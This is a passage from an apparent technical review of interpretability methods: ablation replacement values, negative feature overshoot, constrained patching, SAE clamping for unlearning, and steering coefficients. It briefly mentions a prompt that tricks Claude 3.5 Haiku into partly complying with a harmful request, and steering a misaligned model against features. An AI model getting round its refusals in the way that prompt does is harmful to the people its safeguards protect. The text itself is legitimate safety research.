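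Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was at least twice as large as under resampling, but it was no longer statistically significant, presumably because it varied more from circuit to circuit. When Makou and colleagues added a fifth band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation passed the usual threshold for significance in two of the five models, though they treat this analysis as exploratory. The mean-ablation results therefore leave open whether a small advantage exists. Any gain over the shared connections is also hard to interpret in the three largest models, because those connections alone scored close to zero.

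Makou and colleagues repeated the study on a second task, subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Only the 410M model showed a significant advantage under resampling, of 1.9 points. That advantage fell to 0.2 points with zeros and to roughly nothing with means. But a direct test of the difference between the ablations was not significant after correction for the number of tests. As they point out, a result that is significant under one intervention and not under another does not show that the interventions give different results. The same caution applies to the copying task.

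Their main conclusion depends less on the replacement value. Under resampling, connections found for one group gave the other groups 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave that group. Under mean ablation the range was 66% to 96%, so the connections still helped all groups, although less evenly in the largest model.

The choice between components and connections mattered far more in this study than the choice of value. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 12% when Makou and colleagues preserved only the connections shared by all groups and resampled everything else. It was 97% when they also preserved every other outgoing connection from the same components. But for the IOI circuit, the stricter, connection-level test gave the higher score. A connection outside a circuit can work for or against the right answer, so there is no general reason to expect the stricter test to give a lower score.

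### One head and one feature

In a single experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, described in a forum post, zero ablation of one attention head lowered a feature by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. The author had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and picked out a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find the attention head that drives this feature, the author used 2,000 sequences, each containing a pair of tokens, a short gap, and then the first token of the pair again.

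| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 stands out so clearly that the author had half written up a one-head, one-feature circuit before trying mean ablation. Under mean ablation, ablating any of the heads barely lowers the feature, and head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation, has the largest effect. The choice of replacement value therefore changes the ranking of the heads as well as the size of their effects.

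The paper attributes the reversal to zero being an unnatural output. Alternatively, the feature may depend on head 3's steady contribution, which mean ablation preserves, and not on anything the head computes about the particular repeated word. If so, zero ablation did find a real dependence, but the claim that head 3 detects the repetition would still be wrong.

The result covers one feature in one layer of one model, and the author did not try resampling. It shows that a reversal can happen but not how common reversals are. In the same experiment, removing head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% under both ablations.

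### Results that survive the change

Much larger comparisons have found close agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It examined whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for others.

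Li and Subramani built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, and separately from individual MLP neurons. They estimated the importance of every part on each of 1,000 examples, using two methods that approximate patching without running a separate patch for each part. EAP-IG combines the change in a part's activation with gradients averaged along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a modified signal passed backwards through the network. A task's circuit consists of the parts that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

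Circuits of whole components were consistent. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of the components that mattered on a single example. For neurons, the median was 4%. These percentages measure overlap without any ablation, so switching from zero to mean ablation cannot change them. The switch could have changed only the findings about what happens when a circuit is removed.

Li and Subramani first had to separate the loss of a circuit from the general harm of damaging a model. Removing any large set of parts lowers accuracy, even if none of them has anything to do with the task. They therefore also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and calculated

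necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when intact, 70% with the random set ablated and 20% with the circuit ablated. The necessity is (70 − 20)/90, or 0.56, which excludes the 20 points lost by ablating the random set. This control should also make the measure less sensitive to the replacement value, because an unnatural value lowers accuracy in both runs and part of the drop cancels out.

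For specificity, they compared the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit with the average drop after ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference is the specificity gap. Their main experiments used zeros. They then repeated them with means, calculated at each token position over corrupted prompts of the task under test:

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
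|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both ablations lead to the same conclusion. Removing a task's component circuit harms that task about as much as removing another task's component circuit does, while removing its neuron circuit harms it much more than removing another task's neuron circuit. This difference was larger for neuron circuits than for component circuits in all five models, with either ablation and either method of finding the circuit.

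Individual values were less stable than the averages. For the RelP neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, the specificity gap was 17.9 points with zeros and 29.3 with means. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36. The two ablations can therefore give noticeably different estimates of how specific a particular model's circuits are.

The method used to find the circuit made a bigger difference than the ablation. Under zero ablation, the component circuits had an average necessity of 0.56 when found with EAP-IG and 0.11 when found with RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

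For component circuits, the 0.97 correlation between accuracy drops under the two ablations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these circuits contain a large share of the model's MLP blocks. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B includes about 24 of the model's 26. Losing nearly every MLP block may ruin the model's answers whatever value replaces them, and the two ablations might agree for that reason alone. Only about two MLP blocks are also left for the random control set, so it cannot match that circuit's mix of components, and the circuit's necessity may partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing heads. Both problems affect the neuron circuits less, so their correlations are more informative, though lower (0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP).

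Li and Subramani's result shows robustness only to a change between zero and mean ablation. They did not run resample ablation, which was one side of the main disagreements in the studies by Miller et al. and Makou et al.

### A circuit that keeps its lead on one measure

A study of Indonesian languages gives a more mixed result. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They wanted to retrain only those heads when adapting the models to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, which have little labelled text. Their circuits had about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 53 of the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

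They tested each circuit in two ways. One was faithfulness, measured here by accuracy instead of logit difference. The other was knockout, the share of accuracy lost after ablating the heads inside the circuit. For comparison they ran both tests on other sets of heads of the same size, including random heads from outside the circuit and heads with relevance scores close to zero. The averages over the five languages were:

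| Model and heads | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, zero | Knockout, mean | Knockout, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 89% | 57% | 37% | 35% |
| 1B, random heads | 62% | 55% | 14% | 19% |
| 3B, circuit | 91% | 64% | 30% | 16% |
| 3B, random heads | 62% | 52% | 3% | −2% |
| 3B, near-zero heads | 62% | 70% | 6% | 6% |

The circuit had the largest average knockout in both models under every ablation used. Its lead in faithfulness was less consistent. In the smaller model, zero ablation reduced that lead over random heads from 27 points to 2. In the larger model, the heads with near-zero relevance scores had higher faithfulness than the circuit.

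Nur'aini and colleagues treat knockout as the better guide here. They argue that high faithfulness under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the task. The number of heads replaced may also matter. In the larger model, the knockout test replaces about 53 heads, while the faithfulness test replaces about 620 and leaves the remaining 53 operating under very unusual conditions.

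The researchers pruned their circuits to score well on faithfulness and knockout under mean ablation, so good scores on those measures are partly a result of the selection. They did not use zero ablation to choose the heads, so the circuit's lead in knockout under zero ablation is more independent evidence that the heads matter, even though that lead is smaller in the 3B model.

### Whose mean to use across tasks

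With mean ablation, comparing circuits between tasks also requires choosing which task's mean to use. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating. They searched for a circuit of neurons for each operation, using both mean and zero ablation, and tested each circuit on the other operations.

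One study ran the circuit for reversing on a copying task and filled the ablated neurons with averages from reversing. Li and Subramani instead took their averages from the task under test. Averages from reversing may preserve signals for reversing while the model performs the copying task. If the averages came from copying, the background signals would suit that task, and the circuit might look more transferable than it is. Two papers can therefore both report mean ablation across tasks and still insert different information, though neither study measured the size of this effect.

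### Claims that need no replacement value

Some claims about components avoid the problem because they do not depend on an ablation. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes attention heads that move a token to the next item in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". The paper identifies these heads from the model's weights. Its test runs the vector for "Monday" through the first MLP block and then the head's weights, and converts the result into logits. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in a set that includes numbers, days, months and letters.

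This test does not replace any activation in a running model, so the label cannot change with the replacement value. Gould and colleagues found heads with this label in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. However, the test assumes that the head attends only to the token in question, so it shows what the head would write in that case, not how much the model relies on the head in ordinary text. Measuring that reliance by ablation would require choosing a replacement value.

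### What makes a result fragile

These comparisons differ too much in tasks, models and measures to establish a rule. They suggest some patterns, but these are inferences from a small number of cases.

Comparisons between sets of parts tend to hold up better than absolute scores when the replacement value changes. The knockout effect of the 3B sentiment circuit fell by almost half between mean and zero ablation, but it remained larger than that of every control. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits remained more specific than their component circuits even where the gap changed considerably. A faithfulness score such as 87% includes no such comparison, so any harm done by the replacement value directly affects the score.

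Rankings sometimes change, though. The four Gemma heads changed rank, as did two sets of heads in the 3B sentiment model. In Li and Janson's measurements on IOI, zero ablation and matched ABC prompts gave quite different rankings of the components of GPT-2 small. A large difference is more reliable than a ranking alone. A shift of several points could erase a 2-point advantage but not an average specificity gap of about 30 points.

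The number of activations replaced seems to matter too. Zero ablation did the most damage where researchers replaced nearly everything outside a small circuit, as in the copying task and the sentiment models. But the Gemma result involved replacing only one head and still reversed, so replacing few activations does not guarantee that a result will stay the same under a different replacement value.

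The evidence does not settle whether the use of a feature caused that reversal. The write-up of the Gemma experiment suggests that claims about features may be more sensitive than claims about heads, but the experiment ablated a head and used the feature only to measure the effect. Li and Subramani did ablate features directly, also in Gemma 2 2B, and found circuits about as specific as those made of neurons, with average gaps of 28% and 30% of the intact model's accuracy. But they set the features to zero and did not repeat that part of the study with means. A direct test would ablate the same heads with several replacement values and measure both the feature and the model's final output each time.

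## Pushing features past zero to negative values

Researchers often set a sparse feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, which is called negative overshoot (M < 0). Zero is a normal value for such a feature, but no input can produce a negative one.

Setting features to zero often leaves the model's answer unchanged, so Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work relies on pushing them to negative values to check its explanations. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use M = −1, and go to −5 for one group of features that had little effect at −1. They call their choice of scale "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". OpenAI similarly steers a misaligned model against individual features to see whether its misbehaviour decreases.

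### Why zero often changes too little

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features do play the roles they assign them, but that the experiments capture each mechanism only in part. They describe several limits that would have this effect. A prompt often activates many features with similar roles, so each contributes only partially. Interventions on features also miss whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each intervention covers a limited range of layers, which makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect. Inactive parts of the model may also switch on and dampen the change.

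Redundancy can also hide an effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that when several causes would each be sufficient alone, removing them one at a time can miss all of them.

Some simple arithmetic shows how overshooting could compensate for incomplete capture. Suppose the chosen features carry a share s of some signal, and the rest of the signal has the same effect but lies outside them. Multiplying the features by M leaves Ms + (1 − s) of the signal, which is zero when

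M = 1 − 1/s

If the features carry half of the signal, M = −1 cancels the whole signal. If they carry a sixth, canceling it requires M = −5. But researchers do not know this share, s, in advance. If they make M more negative until the answer changes, and then infer that the features carried only part of the signal, they have assumed that the rest of the signal exists.

The same multiplier can also produce very different amounts of change. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a small research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They sorted the active features into groups by role. The group that promotes D as the first letter has six features, and the group that promotes A as the second letter has one. If every feature had the same activation a, M = −1 would lower the large group's total activation by 12a and the small group's by 2a. M = −5 would lower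 the small group's total by 6a, which is still only half the large group's drop at −1. This helps explain why the single feature had only a minor effect at −1 and a visible one at −5.

Experiments that add features need high strengths too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the antonym features, and inserted synonym features from another prompt. The model switched to synonyms when the inserted features reached about 4 times their activation on that other prompt, and the researchers used 6 times in the reported experiment. In another experiment, they raised a feature to 10 times its activation elsewhere in the text. They acknowledge that the strength in the synonym experiment is unnatural. In a different case study,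 they take the need for high strengths as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Setting features to zero can still be informative if researchers measure a finer effect than whether the model's answer changes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in their circuit diagrams and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the diagrams predicted.

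### How constrained patching works

These experiments use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. A researcher scaling a feature must therefore choose the layers at which to change its contribution. Changing it at every layer during an ordinary run could count the same effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

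Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the feature's activation a.
2. Choose a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output, m'ℓ = mℓ + (M − 1)·a·dℓ. Here mℓ is the recorded output and dℓ is the direction that the feature writes at that layer.
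4. Run the model onwards from the end of the range, keeping the new MLP outputs fixed and the attention patterns as they were in step 1. Later MLP blocks compute their outputs as usual.
5. Measure the later features and the logits.

Fixing the MLP outputs prevents double counting but blocks any indirect effect inside the range. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" work mainly through other features in layers 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the effect on "DAG" to level off as the range approaches layer 13 and to shrink as the range extends beyond it, because the fixed outputs override more of the later steps.

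The layer range, like M, affects the result. For each group in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range that suppressed the answer's logit most. This favours large effects, so a fair comparison would use the same search over layers for control features. They describe their validation as very coarse.

Constrained patching also makes some predictions almost certain to succeed. Suppose a circuit diagram shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of the answer. With attention patterns frozen, A's direct effect on B passes through fixed weights, and the researchers calculated the arrow from A to B from those same weights. Inhibiting A is therefore almost certain to lower the input to B. If the range ends at the layer where B reads its input, agreement with the diagram is guaranteed. Making M more negative enlarges this drop but doesn't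 strengthen the evidence. Predicted changes in C and the answer test the diagram better, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

Large pushes make that test harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues compare the simplified model behind their diagrams to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely near one point and less closely farther away. If the prediction for C fails at M = −5, the diagram may misrepresent the normal computation, or the push may have left the range where the approximation holds.

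An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond to the intervention, which captures the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks. However, it has to convert activations into features and back repeatedly, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual links because it limits indirect effects.

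Freezing attention patterns can change the conclusion even when M is zero. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to comply with a harmful request. After one sentence, the model writes "However" and refuses. When they set the features that respond to new sentences to zero and froze attention patterns, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention patterns change, the same intervention made the model continue to comply. The frozen version suggests that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, while the unfrozen version suggests that the refusal depends on them.

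In a multiple-choice example, Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention locked in the model's answer, so a feature that works by redirecting attention could look irrelevant at any multiplier. The effect of freezing varies with the behaviour, however. In *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026), freezing all attention scores while steering refusal reduced performance by only about 8.75%. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a method for breaking down the attention computation.

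### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known use of M = −1 is an experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". According to Ameisen and colleagues' diagram, the model uses parallel paths. In one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at about 92. Together, the paths produce 95.

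The researchers set each group of features to minus its original activation:

| Inhibited features | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| The pair 6 and 9 | The probable answers spread over a range of 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | The probable answers spread over a wider band |
| Approximate size of either number | Later features for size weaken, and the last-digit path is unaffected |

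When the 6 is inhibited, the model keeps its estimate of the sum's size and answers 98, as though it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues concede that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

The evidence for separate paths is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the 8. Inhibiting the features for a last digit weakened the later last-digit features and left the estimate of size mostly intact, while inhibiting the size features did the reverse. Some of the direct effects were nearly guaranteed, but the effects further downstream were not.

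The model gave 98 with high probability, which suggests that the intervention did more than delete the 6. Deleting it would have left the model with the approximate sum but without one of the last digits, so the model should have spread its probability over several possible endings. The reversed features may have acted as a signal for some other digit, much as a resampled activation brings in another prompt's answer.

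It would help to measure the spread of answers at M = 0, where the features are absent but not reversed, and to check whether inhibiting the 6 switches on the features for the pair 9 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues showed that those features can produce an 8. In a journal citation where the model works out the year of publication from the volume number, they replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If the same features became active in the 36 + 59 experiment, the neat explanation would be more plausible.

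### Negative clamping for unlearning

Unlearning research aims to remove a model's knowledge of a subject while preserving its other abilities. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this by clamping features to a fixed negative value wherever they were active. They tested two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on multiple-choice biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

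Their clearest example is a single feature in Gemma 2B that responds to text about evolution and adaptation. They clamped it to values from 0 to −200 while the model answered one question whose correct answer was A:

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change; A has a probability above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to fall and C begins to rise |
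| −18 to −20 | C reaches a probability above 0.99 |
| Beyond −20 | The answer probabilities stay roughly constant |

The model's loss on ordinary web text barely rose before the answer changed. At more negative values it grew by several orders of magnitude, though from a very low level. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall at any value down to −30.

The feature's highest recorded activation on the biology questions was 10.88. Clamping it to −20 is therefore equivalent to an M of about −1.8 on a token with that activation, and to M = −10 on a token with an activation of 2. Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying activations by a negative constant, but clamping suppressed about as much knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they changed several features at once.

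Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary and that setting features to zero is ineffective. Their cited evidence is the sweep above, which covers one feature and one question. Probabilities close to 1 can also hide a real effect. With two options, a logit difference of 10 gives the correct answer a probability of 99.995%, and halving the difference still leaves it at 99.3%. Saturation is unlikely to fully explain why zeroing seemed ineffective, since they report that A's logit also began to fall only between −10 and −15.

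Some questions may not test the relevant knowledge. For 39 of the 172 questions that met the selection rule, Gemma 2B chose the correct answer in all 24 orderings of the options even when the researchers left out the question. Removing the knowledge might not change these answers.

As in the addition experiment, the model gave its new answer with high probability. Gemma 2B switched from near certainty about A to near certainty about C, whereas a model that had simply lost the knowledge should give each option a probability of about a quarter. When the researchers reordered the options, the intervention made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders. For other features and questions, the number of orders with wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues suggest that this number might depend on whether an intervention destroys the available knowledge or replaces it with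 new information. They note that in both cases the original knowledge remains in the model's weights, because clamping changes only the activations.

They also ran two controls. In the first, they clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Only biology-related features changed the answer with few side effects. The others either had no effect on it or changed it with large side effects. In the second, they used the selected biology features to decide when to intervene, but clamped a random feature in place of each one. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed much less of the knowledge and damaged the model's predictions on web text more. In Gemma 2B, the model used in the single-feature example, the random directions worked as well as the original ones, so a large disturbance at the right tokens may be enough to change its answers, whatever the direction.

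Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, went much further below zero in Gemma 2 2B. One of their methods clamps five biology-related features to −300 when they are active above a small threshold. The other, refusal clamp, watches ten such features. When any of them is active, it clamps a different feature, which an automated labelling system had associated with refusal, to −500. The best result for each method was:

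| Method | Accuracy on target questions | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five features at −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature at −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The fine-tuning method, RMU, changes the model's weights so that its activations become disordered on the target subject. Random guessing would score 25%, so all three methods removed most of the model's advantage over chance. The clamping methods lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 2 to 4 percentage points, while fine-tuning did not lower it.

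Refusal clamp had the largest effect on the target questions, yet the feature it clamps has no obvious connection with biology. If the feature's label is right, a strongly negative value should, if anything, make the model less likely to refuse. Khoriaty and colleagues also searched for text that would make the modified model give the target answers, but it kept producing gibberish, as we would expect if the clamp disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up. The clamp may still be a useful safeguard, but the fall in accuracy does not show that the clamped feature contained the knowledge or that the model normally used that feature.

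### What a negative push can establish

When M = −1 changes an answer and M = 0 does not, the feature may be one part of a larger signal, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect. But the negated feature may instead push against the answer even if the model hardly relied on the original feature, or the intervention may be large enough to disrupt the computation in general.

A sweep over M cannot always tell these apart. Suppose the logit difference on a prompt is 6, of which the feature contributes 0.5, and the output is linear in the feature's activation:

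logit difference = 5.5 + 0.5M

Setting the feature to zero lowers the difference to 5.5, setting M to −1 lowers it to 5, and the answer flips once M goes below −11. The remaining 5.5 might come from similar features that carry the same signal or from an unrelated mechanism, and the sweep produces the same straight line in both cases.

Other measurements can separate the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts in the simplest case, where no other part of the model compensates for the change:

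| Explanation | One feature, M from 1 to 0 | All similar features at M = 0 | Random features, equally large push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is necessary | Large fall | Large fall | Little effect |
| The feature is part of a larger signal | Small fall | Large fall | Little effect |
| The direction only opposes the answer | Little or no fall | Little or no fall | Little effect |
| The push disrupts the model | Little or no fall | Little or no fall | Similar effect |

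The part of the sweep between 1 and 0 provides the evidence about necessity, because those values lie within the feature's normal range. Researchers should record the logit difference there, since it can change gradually while the model's top answer stays the same. In Farrell and colleagues' sweep, the answer changed only at values well below zero, so the experiment provides no evidence that the feature's normal activity affected that answer.

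Zeroing a whole group of features tests whether similar features carry the rest of the signal. It doesn't remove anything the features fail to reconstruct, so a small effect could still mean that the features capture only part of the signal. Patching the entire activation from a matched prompt would also replace the part they miss.

Random features test for general disruption only if the researcher changes them at the same tokens as the target feature, by a vector of the same length, and with the same search over layers. Even a well-matched control cannot show that the model used the target feature, because any direction that happens to push the output away from the answer will also have a larger effect than random ones.

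Comparing similar features is a stricter test of whether negative steering has specific effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to green-related text and promote green-related words. Asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Inhibiting the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. But when the prompt asks for the hex code for green, negative steering on the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue. Negative steering can therefore have a specific effect that depends on the task, which general disruption would not explain.

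Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar features in which only one feature per group changed the answer under negative steering. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which one, and scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 when it was given the texts that activate each feature and the words the feature promotes, and improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later features that each one connects to. These connections come from the transcoder's weights and from activations on ordinary text, so they provide some evidence about a feature's role that does not depend on pushing it below zero.

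Independent evidence matters because pushing a feature below zero can succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can activate such hidden pathways. A negative feature value does not prove that this has happened, since other components can also write against the feature's direction and the resulting residual stream may still be one the model would normally produce. That depends on the size of the push and on everything else in the stream at that token.

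## Choosing and comparing steering coefficients

A steering coefficient α, unlike a multiplier, sets the size of the added vector independently of the feature's existing activation, so the researcher has to choose that size. A very small α changes nothing and a very large one usually produces gibberish, so a claim about what a direction does depends on the α used.

### Three sources of directions

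The simplest direction is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

The second source is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes w·h + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that high values indicate the concept, and w is then used as the direction. The third source is a sparse autoencoder, where v is a feature's direction d.

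A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the first number of an activation, while unrelated noise raises the first and second numbers equally. The difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along the probe direction also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the concept and may matter for something else.

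*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these directions on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2.

| Direction | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe matched the difference of means at detection, but its steering score was less than half as high, even with α tuned separately for each method and concept. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.917 and steering fell slightly, to 0.157. All these steering scores are low compared with the 0.894 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt.

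### What α = 5 can mean

Published coefficients come in at least five units. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scales a probe direction to length one, so α is the length of the added vector. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) multiplies a difference between two activations without rescaling it first. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives α as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses standard deviations of the activation along the direction for small steps, and multiples of the feature's maximum activation for large ones. Wu and colleagues also use multiples of the maximum.

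Consider a layer where the residual stream has an average length of 100. Along some direction the activations have a standard deviation of 2, the matching feature has a maximum activation of 30, and the unscaled difference of means has length 12. A coefficient of 5 then gives:

| Unit of α | Length added at α = 5 | Share of the stream's length | What remains of the original stream after rescaling |
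|---|---|---|---|
| Length-one direction | 5 | 5% | 99.9% |
| Standard deviations | 10 | 10% | 99.5% |
| Unscaled difference of means | 60 | 60% | 86% |
| Maximum activations | 150 | 150% | 55% |
| Average stream length | 500 | 500% | 20% |

The last column reflects the normalisation steps in a transformer, which rescale the stream to a roughly fixed length before each component uses it. Adding a long vector therefore shrinks everything else in the stream. The figures assume that the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation.

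In the first row, α = 5 changes the activations slightly, but in the last two rows it obscures much of what the model had computed. Sofroniew and colleagues use a strength of 0.5 in one of their main experiments. In this example, that strength would add a vector of length 50, ten times as long as the one α = 5 adds in the first row.

Measuring a push as a share of the stream's length indicates how much it may disrupt other computations. Comparing it with the feature's standard deviation or maximum activation indicates whether the model ever reaches such a value on its own. Adding 40 along this direction, for example, would be small by the first measure, at 40% of the stream's length, but large by the second, because the feature never contributes that much on observed text.

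### The response as α grows

In a 2024 study of feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers tested 29 features related to social bias and politics at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. For every feature, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was highest between about −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The edges of the range are approximate because only nine factors were tested. The result also applies to one model and its own scale of factors, so −5 to 5 is not a safe range in general.

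Even within the range of −5 to 5, steering a feature affected answers on other topics. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself raised it by 3.9. A general knowledge test would miss this kind of side effect because the model still answers factual questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues measured the intended effect and the damage separately, using 14 steering factors. As the factor grew, answers followed the user's instruction less, for every method. They tested two layers in each model. At the earlier layer, the concept's presence in the answers rose and then fell, while at the later layer it mostly kept rising. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 overall. The best α under this score is a compromise,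 and weighting fluency against concept differently would give a different best α.

Average curves also hide differences between prompts. A direction with a positive average effect can do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates this problem in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed each direction by averaging many differences, one for each pair of contrasting answers. Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed the same way and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the direction. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single straight direction, in which case no choice of α would make steering reliable.

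Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. They fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the desired and undesired answers as α increased, and defined steerability as the slope of that line. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

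The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In a synthetic setting with a known true direction, the recovered direction tended to be close to the true one when the ratio was high.

Part of the correlation could come from the length of v rather than its quality. If v keeps its original length, a longer v makes each unit of α a larger push, which steepens the slope, and the same length appears in the numerator of the SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested how well individual differences align with v, a measure that ignores length, and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 across the six models. This makes a pure scaling artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because well-aligned differences also have a longer average. The slope also describes only multiple-choice logits, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

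### Small steps and large ones

Researchers often choose a feature because its activation correlates with some behaviour, then steer with it. Guo and colleagues asked whether the correlation predicts the effect. They tested sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. For a step of size s along a feature's direction d, they measured

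realised slope = [F(h + s·d) − F(h − s·d)] / 2s

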